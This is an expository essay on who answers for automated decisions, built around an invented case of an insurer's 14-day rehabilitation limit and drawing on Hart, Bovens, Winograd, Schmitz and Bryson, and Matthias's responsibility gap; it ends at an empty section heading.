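# Moral and Professional Accountability for Automated Decisions

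## Legal liability, accountability and commitment to a result

Banks, insurers, courts and public agencies use computer systems to decide, for example, who gets a loan, how long a stay in a clinic should last and which prisoner goes free early. An automated decision is one about a person or a case that a computer system makes, or largely settles before a human approves it. Lawyers, philosophers, scholars of public administration and computer scientists have all written about who should answer for such a decision when it turns out badly, often using the same few words with different meanings. Part of this writing concerns legal liability, which means that the law requires someone to pay for a harm, repair it or be punished for it. Another part concerns responsibility that a legal ruling can leave unaddressed. Whether a court finds nobody liable or orders a company to pay, there may have been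 no person who took responsibility for making sure the decision was right for the individual it affected.

An invented case helps to distinguish liability, accountability, professional duty and commitment to a result. A seventy-year-old woman breaks her hip. After the operation she moves to a rehabilitation clinic, and her health insurer pays for the stay. On day 14 the insurer's computer system ends the payments because it has a 14-day limit for broken hips. Her contract allows this. She still cannot walk, and she lives alone up two flights of stairs. One can ask whether anyone is legally liable, who must explain the decision and to whom, whether any professional's duty applies, and whether anyone is committed to her being able to go home safely.

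### How the system arrives at day 14

The insurer's system is rule-based, meaning that it applies explicit if-then rules that someone wrote in advance. If the diagnosis is a hip fracture and the patient has spent 14 days in rehabilitation, then payment stops. A manager who designs the insurer's cover chose the 14-day limit, and a programmer turned it into code. Every night the program checks each patient's file against the rule and sends the letter if both conditions are met. The classic rule-based programs are the "expert systems" of the 1980s, which chained many rules together so that the conclusion of one could satisfy the condition of the next. Anyone with access to the code can find the rule that stopped the payments and ask who wrote it. But the rule covers only the facts that its author thought to include, and the author did not include stairs.

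A learned system would produce its estimate differently. Its developers would collect the records of many thousands of earlier patients, including their ages, diagnoses, other illnesses and days in rehabilitation. A training procedure would then repeatedly adjust numbers inside the program until its estimates of the length of stay came close to the lengths in the records. Given the new patient's file, the program may again estimate 14 days, though nobody wrote that number into it. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* that such techniques reach their goals without an explicit set of instructions, which leaves more uncertainty about the outputs than there is with ordinary software. The records also show how long earlier patients stayed, which may differ from how long they needed to stay. If insurers sent many of them home too soon, the program's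 estimates will reflect that.

Either kind of system may decide, meaning that its output takes effect with no further human step, or only recommend, meaning that "14 days" appears on the screen of a human reviewer whose job is to check, approve or override it. According to a slide from a 1979 IBM presentation, reproduced in the Blog of the APA's *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023), nobody can hold a computer accountable, so a computer "must never make a management decision". But a recommendation can also settle a case. Merel Noorman, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, describes American judges who relied on risk scores in sentencing although the formula was a trade secret and they did not fully understand how it worked. An insurance reviewer who sees only a number and a button marked "confirm" is in much the same position.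 Porter and colleagues mention a more cautious proposal from medicine, under which hospitals would use only tools that present information without making a direct recommendation, at least until lawmakers revise product liability for AI. Such a tool would show the results of the patient's walking tests and leave the date to a clinician.

### Liability and the other kinds of responsibility

If the patient sues for breach of contract she will lose, because the insurer kept to the contract. She might then claim negligence. Alexander Greenberg's *What does it say about me?* describes the everyday idea of negligence, in which someone causes harm by taking less care than they should have, as when a doctor prescribes a drug without finding out that the patient is allergic to it. A common-law court requires more. According to Porter and colleagues, the insurer must have owed her a duty of care and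 breached it, the breach must have caused her harm, and the harm must fall within what the duty covers. An insurer that promised to pay for 14 days and did so can argue that it never had a duty to see her walking again. Courts in different countries might take different views, but quite possibly nobody is liable.

Liability is only one thing people mean by "responsible". The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart used a story about a drunken sea captain who loses his ship to distinguish several senses of the word. Karin Boxer quotes and examines the story in her chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. Hart's senses apply to the insurer's case as follows.

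| Kind of responsibility | The sea captain | The rehabilitation case |
|---|---|---|
| Role | His post obliged him to keep passengers and crew safe | The manager has charge of the rules on cover; the clinic's physiotherapist has charge of the patient's walking |
| Causal | His drinking lost the ship, or the winter storms did, as he maintained | The rule, the diagnosis in the file and the payment software together stopped the payments |
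| Legal liability | Courts found him criminally negligent and liable for the loss of life and property | Possibly nobody |
| Moral liability | He deserves blame for the deaths | Open: it depends on what the people behind the rule knew and could do |
| Capacity | Doctors judged him sane enough to answer for his actions | The people involved have this capacity; the software does not |

Causal responsibility is the broadest kind. Porter and colleagues adopt a test from legal theory under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. Without the rule, the remaining conditions would not have stopped the payments, so the rule and the manager's choice of it are both causes. By the same test, the nurse who correctly typed "hip fracture" into the file is also a cause, though nobody would blame the nurse. Causing a harm is therefore far from sufficient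 for fault. It is also not strictly necessary for liability, since *What's my role?* (2024) notes that a party can be vicariously responsible without having contributed to the harm at all.

Porter and colleagues argue that an AI system can bear neither legal nor moral responsibility, because no legal system recognises it as a person and because it cannot choose to act differently. They accept that institutions can bear both, though they think an institution's moral agency ultimately reduces to that of its human members.

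### When it is fair to blame someone

Philosophers usually hold that blame requires both control and knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the knowledge condition with the example of John, who presses a wall button that starts a treadmill Mary is standing on. She falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems not to be to blame. On the fullest version of the condition, he is to blame only if he was aware of what he was doing, its moral significance, its likely consequences and some alternative open to him. Hart described much the same conditions as capacities. According to Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, he required that a person be able to understand the considerations that bear on an action and control their own behaviour.

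Ignorance is not always an excuse. If John threw away the operating booklet unread, most philosophers would trace his mistake back to that act and blame him. The manager who set the 14-day limit is in a similar position if she never asked how many patients could walk when their payments ended. Philosophers disagree about how far this reasoning goes. Michael Zimmerman, Gideon Rosen and Neil Levy have argued that a failure to find out is blameworthy only if it goes back to some act or omission that the person knew to be wrong at the time. Few busy managers ever think that they are doing wrong by not asking, so on this view few would be to blame. Opponents reply that people could then escape blame by not thinking about what they do, and many of them look instead to what a person could reasonably have foreseen. Their reply is fairly persuasive in an organisation, where not asking takes no effort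 and may save money. A person who sets a limit on rehabilitation can foresee that some patients will reach it unable to walk.

Control also fails in more ordinary ways. A reviewer whose screen has no override option cannot keep the payments going, whatever she knows about the patient. The programmer controlled the code, but months or years earlier and without any knowledge of this woman. As Noorman observes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, designers determine in advance how a system will decide and rarely see the people its decisions affect. A learned system further weakens both control and knowledge, and some philosophers conclude that it can open a responsibility gap, in which harm occurs but no human is fairly to blame.

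Liability can exist without personal fault. Suppose a clerk carelessly enters the wrong admission date and the payments stop on day 4. If the clerk's carelessness amounts to a legal wrong, the insurer is vicariously liable as the employer, even if its directors ran the company with every care. Similarly, if a defective walking frame collapses under the patient, the manufacturer owes her compensation without proof that it was careless, where strict product liability applies.

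People can also be at fault when no court holds them liable. Suppose the manager had figures showing that a third of hip patients could not walk on day 14, and kept the limit because it was cheap. She knew about the problem and could have changed the limit, but the contract would still protect her decision. Porter and colleagues discuss a real case close to this one. An Uber vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver, who had certainly been negligent, pleaded guilty to endangerment and was the only party held criminally liable. Prosecutors did not charge Uber's self-driving unit, although the engineering failures behind the accident are well documented.

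### Who must explain, and to whom

None of this obliges anyone to talk to the patient. That obligation belongs to accountability, which *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens's 2007 article about European government, treats as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be an official or an organisation. The forum can be a person, such as a superior or a journalist, or a body such as a court, a parliament or an audit office.

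An appeals panel that could question the manager, find the decision unjustified and order the payments to resume would complete the accountability relation. Other things an insurer might offer the patient fall short. A letter with the words "benefit limit reached" only informs her. The insurer could publish all its rules on its website, but Bovens does not count transparency as accountability, because openness alone does not ensure that a particular forum examines anything. A telephone line on which an employee reads the rule aloud lets her ask a question but gives no one the power to act on the answer.

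Scholars disagree on whether consequences are essential, and some hold that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens thinks that without the possibility of a sanction the actor merely hands over information. But he prefers the milder word "consequences" to include ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but still obtain redress for people. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies the same scheme to AI, is just as strict about sanctions, and adds a last step in which the judgement leads to a change in the system. This step is useful in the example because if the panel restores this patient's payments but leaves the rule alone, the next person with a broken hip gets the same letter on day 14.

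An insurer may face demanding accountability and still owe this patient nothing. In *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, Lechterman (2021) uses the philosopher Jeremy Waldron's distinction between agent accountability, which is owed to whoever delegated a task, and forensic accountability, which concerns wrongs by general moral or legal standards. His example is the World Bank, which two political scientists found to be remarkably accountable to the governments that authorise it but remarkably unaccountable to the people its decisions affect. Likewise, the insurer's manager may report to the finance director every quarter on the cost of hip fractures, face hard questions and lose a bonus over the answers, while the patient has no part in the conversation.

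Helen Nissenbaum also holds that people can be accountable for what their subordinates, pets or machines have done without being at fault, a view Lechterman contrasts with a stricter philosophical usage. *Roots of Responsibility* suggests why someone might be accountable but not liable. The duty to account for conduct plausibly rests on being able to understand and follow reasons, and liability on having acted voluntarily. The reviewer with no override button may have had no real choice, but she can still tell a panel what she saw on the screen and why she pressed "confirm".

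Outsiders often cannot tell who contributed what to a large organisation's actions. Bovens writes that courts commonly avoid this difficulty by turning to the organisation as a whole, without worrying too much about which official did what. This is a practical way to get a victim paid, but it also means a company can pay in full without any individual in it having to explain anything.

Professional accountability, by contrast, is accountability to the standards and disciplinary bodies of one's occupation, and it applies to individuals. After a medical error, a tribunal of peers tries to establish how far the physician's work met the profession's standards. The physiotherapist and the doctor at the clinic answer to such bodies for how they treat the patient, but they did not stop the payments. The manager and the programmer, who together produced the rule, do not belong to such a profession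 in this example. If the insurer employs a physician to approve the system's outputs, that physician may have a professional duty regarding the decision itself, though how much it requires of someone who has never examined the patient is a further question.

### Being committed to the result

Someone committed to a result makes it their own concern that the decision turns out right in the case at hand, beyond whether everyone followed the procedure. The closest idea in Bovens's work is accountability as a virtue, meaning a good quality in officials and organisations. His later paper *Two Concepts of Accountability* distinguishes this from accountability as a mechanism, the relation with a forum. But even the virtue is not quite commitment, because an official can welcome questions, explain herself honestly and accept correction without making it her concern whether the decision is right for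 the patient.

Hart came closer when he described the "responsible person", who takes duties seriously, thinks about them and makes serious efforts to fulfil them, which he classed as a form of role-responsibility. Boxer objects, in Pulman, that it is too different to belong there, since a person must already have a responsibility before anyone can call them irresponsible, so having a duty is separate from caring about it. Porter and colleagues report a related point from the ethicist Jessica Nihlén Fahlquist, that one can define and assign roles, whereas people take on this more open-ended sort of responsibility voluntarily. If so, the insurer can appoint someone to look after hip-fracture cases and still fail to obtain their commitment. The computer scientist Terry Winograd used a notion of this kind to argue that there are things machines cannot do.

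The difference would show before day 14. A committed person at the insurer would call the clinic on day 12, learn that the patient cannot manage stairs, and extend the stay or find her a place on a ground floor. If they lacked the authority, they would go to someone who had it. They might call again a week after she went home. She could still fall, because commitment does not guarantee success. Bovens describes accountability as retrospective by nature, but it can prompt some of the same behaviour, since people who expect a bad verdict often change course in advance. However, they tend to change what the forum examines, and a panel that checks only whether the insurer applied its rule correctly gives nobody a reason to ask about stairs. The physiotherapist wants the patient to walk and may well have asked, but she has no say over the payments, and the manager who does has never heard of the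 patient.

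## The view that a person must be committed to the result

In a talk at Stanford University in April 1987, the computer scientist Terry Winograd explained why he thought people who work with rule-based programs tend to lose their commitment to results. Around 1970 he had written SHRDLU, a program that obeyed English commands about a small world of toy blocks, but later lost faith in this kind of work. *The Boundaries of Humanity* (Sheehan and Sosna, 1991) published the talk as "Thinking Machines: Can There Be? Are We?". *Mind <> Computer* (Gams, Paprzycki and Wu, 1995) reprinted it in a special issue on whether Winograd and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, another early critic, had been right about artificial intelligence, and the editors believed they had.

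### How a result comes to belong to no one

Winograd criticized the expert systems of the 1980s, whose builders wrote rules based on interviews with specialists. According to one textbook rule, if the sulfate ion test is positive, the spilled material is sulfuric acid. Each rule holds only in some circumstances, but the builders hoped that many rules together would cope with circumstances nobody had considered. Winograd called this "patchwork rationalism" and thought the hope was misplaced. The person who writes rules for acid spills may not think of rain leaking into the building, or of a bottle with the wrong label. A chemist would use common sense in such cases, but the program would keep applying its rules. Adding more rules did not obviously help. CADUCEUS, a program for medical diagnosis, had 6,500 rules relating symptoms to one another. After fifteen years of development it was still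 not on the market, and by one report it gave the correct diagnosis in only 75 percent of carefully selected test cases.

The words in the rules can also be ambiguous. A doctor who asks a nurse "Is the patient eating?" may want to know whether the patient is having lunch now, whether someone with anorexia has eaten enough today, or whether a patient has taken any food by mouth since surgery. The nurse usually knows which is meant. In an expert system, each term needs one fixed meaning shared by everyone who writes or reads the rules. Similarly, the insurer's file might record that a patient is "fit for discharge", which a surgeon could take to mean that her wound has healed and a physiotherapist that she can climb stairs.

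Winograd then compared these programs to bureaucracy, because both replace judgement with the systematic application of explicit rules. He accepted that this brings the speed, precision and predictability for which the sociologist Max Weber praised bureaucratic offices. But he also cited James March and Herbert Simon's observation that officials who absorb their organisation's rules become rigid and get into more difficulty with its clients. Winograd found it ironic that Simon, also a founder of artificial intelligence, saw this weakness in rule-following people but not in rule-following programs. Winograd thought that programs and bureaucracies both work best in a stable, repetitive world where exceptions are rare.

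In Winograd's comparison, a clerk who sees the job as applying rules correctly will say "I just follow the rules", and someone who works with an expert system will say "That's what the knowledge base says". Both care about following the procedure faithfully and lose sight of whether the outcome was appropriate. Winograd thought that neither the rule's author nor the person applying it could make up for this. The author cannot be committed to what the rule does in a situation that the author could not foresee. The person applying it did not write it and does not know how the program combined it with other rules, so that person cannot be committed to the result either. He concluded that "the result belongs to no one". In the case of the woman with the broken hip, the author is the manager who never thought of stairs, and the person applying the rule is the reviewer who presses "confirm".

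Winograd added that by commitment he meant something more general than the accountability people argue about in court, so a judge who ordered the insurer to pay would not resolve his objection. He offered no data for the psychological part of his claim, that working with rules makes people care less about outcomes, but psychologists have since run experiments on it.

One objection is that whoever wrote the rule is responsible for the result. Alrawashdeh (2023), in *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, distinguishes original decisions, which lay down a rule, from derivative decisions, which carry it out. For example, a nurse in an emergency department follows the hospital's guidelines and gives a young woman with chest pain low priority, because heart trouble is unlikely at her age. She has a heart attack while waiting. Alrawashdeh holds that if the guidelines overlooked such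 cases, the people who wrote them are responsible and the nurse is excused, because he would have violated his professional duties by departing from them.

This is a sensible way to assign blame afterwards, but it does less for the woman in the waiting room. The people who wrote the guidelines are elsewhere, and on this account the nurse has done his job once he has put her in the correct place in the queue. Winograd was worried about the time she spends waiting, when somebody could still have noticed that she was getting worse. Alrawashdeh's conclusion is also closer to Winograd's than her example suggests, because she would let computers decide only where the decision traces back to a person willing to take responsibility for it.

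### What a speaker takes on

Winograd's idea of commitment comes from a theory of language. The philosopher J.L. Austin pointed out that some sentences act on the world without describing it. An employer who says "You're hired" in the right circumstances gives the listener a job. John Searle applied the idea to ordinary acts such as asking a question or agreeing to do something, and Jürgen Habermas extended it to statements of fact. On his account, someone who makes an assertion or a promise makes a commitment that the hearer can rely on. The speaker offers to act in certain ways in certain situations and must be ready to do so if the hearer accepts the offer.

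Suppose a physiotherapist tells an insurer, "She can go home on Friday." If the insurer asks whether that includes climbing two flights of stairs, the physiotherapist has to explain what she meant or take the statement back. If the insurer relies on her and the patient falls on the stairs, the physiotherapist is accountable for what she said, even if she chose her words carefully. According to Winograd, human language is too ambiguous for a speaker to fix in advance everything a sentence implies, so the speaker instead makes a commitment "to make good what cannot be fully made precise". A program can print the same sentence, and it will look like an assertion, but the program cannot take part in the conversation needed to make it good.

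Winograd had worked out much of this with Fernando Flores in *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986). In a passage quoted in Buteau's *Lessons from Terry Winograd*, they treat the machine as an intermediary and attribute the commitment in its language to "those who produce the system". This seems to conflict with the later essay, in which whoever writes a rule cannot be committed to its unforeseen consequences. Perhaps the two are consistent if we distinguish incurring a commitment from living up to it. People who put the system into use invite others to rely on its output, and so incur an obligation to them. But they may be unable to meet that obligation, because they never hear about it when the output is wrong.

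The theory of language also gives a reason to think that the essay overstates its conclusion. If commitment means being ready to make good what one could not spell out in advance, then it does not require foresight. A roofer who guarantees a roof for ten years commits to coming back to repair it, without having foreseen each storm. The manager could make a similar commitment to hip patients without ever having thought of stairs, if she arranged to hear about patients who cannot walk on day 14 and kept the authority to extend their stay. The example includes no such arrangement, so Winograd's description fits it. But the fault then lies more in how the insurer has organised the work, which it could change, than in the use of rules as such.

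### Programs that nobody understands

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, had raised a related worry a decade earlier in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). Large programs grow over many years as successive programmers patch them. The original programmers leave, and eventually nobody can explain what criteria the program uses to reach its results. Organisations that depend on such a program keep using it anyway, and they become reluctant to change it because changing one part may break another that no one remembers. Weizenbaum thought that people in this position could no longer take responsibility for decisions the program makes or shapes.

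His argument adds to Winograd's that putting things right takes knowledge as well as willingness. The roofer can come back and repair the roof because she knows how roofs work. If the manager learned that patients were going home too early, but no one at the insurer understood the payment software well enough to alter it safely, her willingness would achieve little. She could still pay for extra days by hand, and an insurer that could not do even that would have given up a great deal of control.

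People often cite the IBM training slide on computers and management decisions as an early statement of the same concern, but its origin is uncertain. Willison's *A computer can never be held accountable* traces the image to a February 2017 tweet, apparently its first appearance online. The user who posted it had found the page among their father's work documents and said it came from a 1979 internal training. A flood destroyed the original in 2019. IBM's archivists could not find a copy, though branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived. The slide may well be genuine, but it is poor evidence of what IBM as a company thought or required.

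The slide's argument is also incomplete. Its ban on management decisions by computers follows only if whoever makes a decision must also answer for it. An insurer could reject this premise and appoint a director to answer for everything the software decides. It could also comply with the slide's exact wording by having a reviewer press "confirm" four hundred times a day. Winograd's test is harder to satisfy in both cases, because it would require the director or the reviewer to care how the patient gets on at home.

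### Learned systems and language models

Much of what Winograd wrote about the abilities of machines is no longer true of the leading systems. Language models, which learn from very large amounts of text, can now usually tell from the conversation what "Is the patient eating?" means. A model that read the patient's whole file, including a physiotherapist's note about the stairs, might well recommend a longer stay where the 14-day rule would end it. In the essay that Sheehan and Sosna published, Winograd had accepted that the problems of fixed meanings and narrow domains need not affect a system that develops through experience, although he regarded the neural networks of his day as an unproved hypothesis.

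The rigidity of machines is now a weak basis for requiring human commitment, but the argument for commitment does not depend on it. The argument requires only that the system's makers and users are both too far removed from the individual result to commit to it. The makers of a learned system are, if anything, further removed. A team that trains a model chooses the records and the measure of success, but nobody on the team could explain, as the manager could, why the limit is 14.

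Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus described part of the difficulty in a 1988 essay that Gams and colleagues reprinted beside Winograd's. A neural network learns from examples and then has to treat new cases of the same type in the same way. But it may have learned a different definition of "the same type" from the one its designer had in mind, if both fitted the training examples equally well. The difference becomes apparent only when the network produces something unexpected. A program that had learned how long insurers used to pay, rather than how long patients needed, could be right for thousands of people and then fail someone who lives alone. The designers could not have foreseen the error by checking their rules, because they did not write the program as a set of rules. A large learned model is therefore hard to understand from its first day in use, unlike Weizenbaum's programs, which became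 incomprehensible through years of patching.

Learned systems make it easier to give another kind of commitment, one about error rates, because their developers can test them on past cases and measure how often they are wrong. A manager could promise, for example, to keep the share of patients who go home too early below 3 percent. That would be a real commitment, and probably better for patients as a group than a rule that nobody checks. But it gives no one a reason to telephone the clinic about a particular woman, who may be among the 3 percent.

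Language models raise a further problem because they produce sentences in the form of promises. Suppose the insurer's chatbot tells the patient, "We will cover your stay until you can manage the stairs." The letter with the words "benefit limit reached" was less helpful, but it gave her no such assurance to rely on. On Habermas's account, the chatbot's sentence counts as a promise only if a speaker is ready to make it good. The model has no money and no authority over payments. The people at the insurer who have both did not see the sentence, and neither did the engineers at the company that trained the model. Winograd and Flores would look to those who produce the system, but here at least two organisations produced it and neither wrote the words. A court could bind the insurer to what its chatbot said. But until someone at the insurer takes up the promise, the patient is relying on a commitment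 that no person has made.

The harder case for Winograd is a system that acts as a committed person would. Software that can use a telephone might make the same calls to the clinic and the patient, and extend the stay when she needs it. If it did this reliably, she would be better off than with a human reviewer who does none of it. Somebody would still have to decide that the software should make these calls, notice when it stops, and answer to the patient when it gets something wrong. But that commitment belongs to the people who run the service, so it is less important that a person handles each case. Winograd's argument supports having someone who is committed to the result, but it does not by itself show that this person must make the decision.

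### Why public offices need people who can answer

In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) argue that public offices in particular need human moral agents, meaning beings who can hold responsibility for what they do. They say the two purposes of these offices are to carry out legislation faithfully and to provide stewardship, which means keeping the state stable and able to act for the public good over the long term.

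Carrying out legislation requires a chain of responsibility from each official up to elected representatives. Superiors can keep officials to their duties because officials care about their rank, income and liberty. Schmitz and Bryson think an AI system cannot be part of this chain because nobody can rely on the threat of a penalty to control its behavior. A designer can make a system respond to rewards and penalties, but can just as easily make it stop responding, and an operator can delete its memory of a penalty. Some philosophers propose to discipline software by modifying or deleting it. Schmitz and Bryson consider this maintenance, and compare it to swatting a fly and calling that an attribution of responsibility. They set aside whether a machine could be conscious or feel pain, since their argument depends only on whether penalties work dependably.

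Stewardship depends on officials' judgement. No set of instructions can cover every case that comes before a public office, so officials have to interpret vague laws and reconcile conflicting orders. Following the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, Schmitz and Bryson add that it helps if officials differ in their moral outlook. One official might question an instruction that another would carry out, and a third might report wrongdoing. An office that replaced many such people with one AI system would lose these differences, even if the system were perfectly neutral, and might find it harder to resist a government with extreme aims.

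Schmitz and Bryson use the term "ethics sink" for an arrangement in which people wrongly treat something as a moral agent and so hide that no one is answering for the decision. For example, an office might tell a claimant only that "the assistant assessed your case". They insist that such arrangements result from choices about design and purchasing, and that AI does not make them inevitable. They say an office should keep clear human lines of accountability, make sure its staff can verify what a system produces, and introduce AI only where it does not damage legislation or stewardship. They also require that the people who answer for decisions have some discretion as well as something to lose, because a person who can be punished but could not have acted differently only absorbs the blame.

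They view bureaucracy much more favourably than Winograd does. They describe a "public service bargain", a term from the political scientists Christopher Hood and Martin Lodge, in which officials give up some freedom to act on their own convictions and in exchange carry little or no blame for decisions that comply with the rules. This is quite close to "I just follow the rules", the attitude Winograd deplored. A public office could therefore fully meet their first condition, with a named official at every step who fears for her promotion, and still employ nobody committed to the claimant's result. They come closer to him when they discuss discretion and differing consciences, since an official who questions an instruction is usually concerned about what it will do to someone.

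The requirement that staff can verify outputs is also harder to meet than Schmitz and Bryson allow. They argue that an official can check whether a system works without understanding its mechanism. Their example is software that highlights the disputed points in two documents, which the official can check by reading both. But the file and the output do not show whether 14 days of rehabilitation is enough for this patient, and someone would have to speak to her or to the clinic. Schmitz and Bryson's claim that such checking is always feasible in a bureaucracy therefore seems too strong. They base it on what they call a loose assumption that laws and decisions stay readable to humans. Where checking is possible, it may take most of the time that the software was meant to save.

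### Whether anyone can check a commitment

The chief objection to relying on commitment is older than expert systems. In 1940 Carl Friedrich, a political scientist at Harvard, argued that modern government had become too technical for a legislature to direct in detail. He thought a responsible official acts on the best available expert knowledge and on public sentiment. Superiors can encourage such responsibility but cannot simply enforce it, and fellow experts who can judge the work must do much of the checking.

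Herman Finer, a British political scientist, answered him in 1941. Finer took responsibility to mean that one party is accountable to another for something definite, and that the second can correct or dismiss the first. He did not deny that officials have consciences, but he thought an inner sense of duty could not replace outside control, because officials can be sincerely mistaken about what the public needs, and because people with power sooner or later abuse it if no one can punish them. He wanted elected representatives to decide what officials do in as much detail as was technically feasible.

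Finer's objection applies to the insurer. An employee who extends stays because she cares about patients is spending other people's premiums, and she may be more generous to patients who are charming on the telephone. Another employee may say that he cares and do nothing. The patient cannot tell them apart, and neither can the insurer if it simply trusts them both.

Someone who shares Winograd's view can reply that outside control only works if the people involved are committed. An appeals panel looks at cases after the event and judges what it has been told. Somebody has to find out about the stairs first, and no legislature or board of directors will have written an instruction about them. Friedrich's point about technical detail is much the same as Schmitz and Bryson's point that instructions cannot cover every case.

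A second reply draws on the theory of language. Commitment, in the sense that Winograd took from Habermas, is an engagement to another person, so much of it is visible to others. The clinic knows whether anyone called on day 12, and the patient knows whether the employee who promised to look into her case came back with an answer. A supervisor could check both without knowing what the employee feels. This partly answers Finer's objection, because it turns commitment into conduct that others can observe and correct. But once the insurer starts counting calls on day 12, an employee can get credit for a call without asking anything useful.

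### Recording who promised what

Winograd and Flores tried to support commitments between people with the Coordinator, a program for exchanging messages inside an organisation. Its design is based on the observation that a request normally leads to an acceptance, a refusal or a proposal to change the conditions, each of which requires a further step. The program keeps track of requests, promises, dates and declarations that the work is done. A conversation is complete when neither party is waiting for the other to act. If the clinic and the insurer both used it, the physiotherapist could ask for seven more days, and the request would stay open until the manager accepted, refused or offered something else.

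Winograd wanted to treat expert knowledge in a similar way, with a computer recording who wrote each rule, in what context, and where to look for clarification. He also mentioned Robert Howard's research on World Bank staff who evaluated loans and took computers on visits to borrowers. Because staff and borrowers could try out different figures together, they began to discuss the assumptions behind the numbers, and the staff sometimes changed theirs. An insurer that put the manager's name and reasons next to the 14-day limit would at least give the physiotherapist someone to ask.

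Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, criticised the Coordinator in *Do Categories Have Politics?* (Suchman, 1993). She argued that designers who build on Austin and Searle's speech act theory bring in an agenda of discipline and control over the members of an organisation. People at work say things that are vague, tentative or half joking, often for good reasons, but the program makes them declare which kind of act each message is. In the journal version of the paper, she called this a system for "intention-accounting". When she later answered Winograd and others, she said the central issue was who gets to define the categories.

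*Categories, Disciplines, and Social Coordination* (Winograd, 1994) used her comparison with accounting to argue against her. Winograd's grandfather had run a small business by putting customers' money in his pocket and paying suppliers out of it. This worked until the business grew and the tax authorities wanted more than his memory of the transactions. A firm with 10,000 employees around the world could not operate if each of them invented their own method of bookkeeping, and Winograd thought that promises at work needed a shared structure for the same reason. He denied that he and Flores had ever meant their categories as a full account of human conversation.

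He also conceded that explicit records of commitments suit some settings better than others. Software of this type had worked much better for handling engineering changes in a large manufacturing division than among researchers in a telecommunications laboratory, who were used to working with little formal structure. He accepted that designers can represent work properly only if the people who do the work take part, and he called it a dangerous form of blindness to believe that any representation captures what matters to people in a situation.

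Winograd argues persuasively that large organisations need some record of who has promised what, but his comparison with bookkeeping is weaker where power is involved. A clerk who receives a request from her boss through the Coordinator can hardly press "decline", so the program may record a promise when she is only obeying. By Habermas's standard she has made no real offer. The record would be more useful to the patient if it bound people higher up, so that a manager had to reply to a physiotherapist's request. Even then, the manager could refuse the seven extra days within a minute, and the program would treat the conversation as complete because neither side would be waiting for the other.

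## The view that sometimes nobody can fairly be blamed

Philosophers who believe in a "responsibility gap", a term Andreas Matthias introduced, argue that people who took every care may not deserve blame when a learned system causes harm. This differs from Winograd's complaint that nobody is committed to the result.

### Why a learning machine may leave nobody to blame

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) begins with ordinary machines. A manufacturer specifies what a machine will do, and a person who uses it as specified accepts responsibility for the results. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because buyers don't expect that. Responsibility depends on control in both cases, and sometimes nobody has enough control. A NASA technician who steers a vehicle on Mars waits 20 minutes for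 each radio signal to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm, no one is responsible and society bears the loss.

Now suppose that the vehicle steers itself and learns. It stores a picture of each stretch of ground it crosses, with an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and uses these records to judge new terrain. Then it falls into a hole. The operator gave no command. The programmer can reply that the method was sound and that the decision depended on experience the vehicle gathered on Mars.

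1. It is fair to blame a person for what a machine does only if that person knew the relevant facts and had enough control over the machine.
2. The makers and users of a learning machine may lack both the knowledge and the control.
3. It makes no sense to blame the machine.
4. So a learning machine can cause harm for which it is fair to blame nobody.

Matthias argues only for the first two premises, because he thinks the gap concerns the human side. Most of his paper supports the second by describing how programmers have gradually lost control of their programs. In an ordinary program, the programmer writes every line and can find and correct any mistake. In an expert system, the programmer may not know the order in which the system will apply its rules, but can still read and change them, so the insurer's 14-day rule creates no gap of this kind. With a neural network, the programmer can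 only try out examples and watch the results.

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, and it may keep learning while in use. Lifts in an office tower might learn to wait at the 34th floor during a week-long conference, then have to unlearn this afterwards. They cannot adapt without making mistakes, and one mistake may leave an executive waiting for half an hour and missing an expensive meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will become as short as possible in the long run, but that proof does not apply to any individual wait. Matthias rejects statistics as an answer for the same reason. Even if 97 percent of lifts work almost perfectly, that figure does not establish who is responsible when one of them fails.

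Adding a human supervisor does not always help. Matthias discusses a program that checks biopsy images for lung cancer in rural areas without an experienced pathologist. Its designers made it more likely to raise false alarms than to miss cancers, which is the less dangerous error. A healthy patient may still suffer badly from a wrong diagnosis, even though the programmer did the best anyone could. Requiring an experienced pathologist to confirm each result would defeat the program's purpose.

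Matthias thinks society cannot realistically do without such machines. That is plausible for a village with no pathologist, but much less plausible for an insurer, which could phone the clinic instead. His argument is also strongest for machines that keep learning while in use. If a system stops learning before release, its makers can test the version people will use, though not in every situation it will face.

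In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asks who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon did something that would normally count as a war crime. He considers the designers, the officer who ordered its use and the machine itself. In a passage quoted by Danaher (2017) in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, Sparrow says that the more autonomous the weapon is, the less proper it is to hold its designers or the officer responsible. An army could insist on blaming the officer, but it would then sometimes blame him for actions he could not control. The machine cannot be responsible either, because nobody can punish it. Matthias regards giving up such machines as unrealistic, but Sparrow recommends giving up autonomous weapons. He argues that using them would be unethical because a just war requires that someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it.

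A few writers doubt the premise that a machine cannot be blamed. Thomas Hellström suggests that a system trained through rewards and penalties might respond to something like praise and blame. In *Mind the Gap* (2022), Goetze replies that retraining a system does not hold anyone responsible, and Schmitz and Bryson argue much the same. Matthias himself later proposed criteria under which machines could have purely legal responsibility, in *From coder to creator* (2009). Even if lawmakers adopted these criteria, meeting them would not show that a machine deserves blame.

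### Users who cannot check the system

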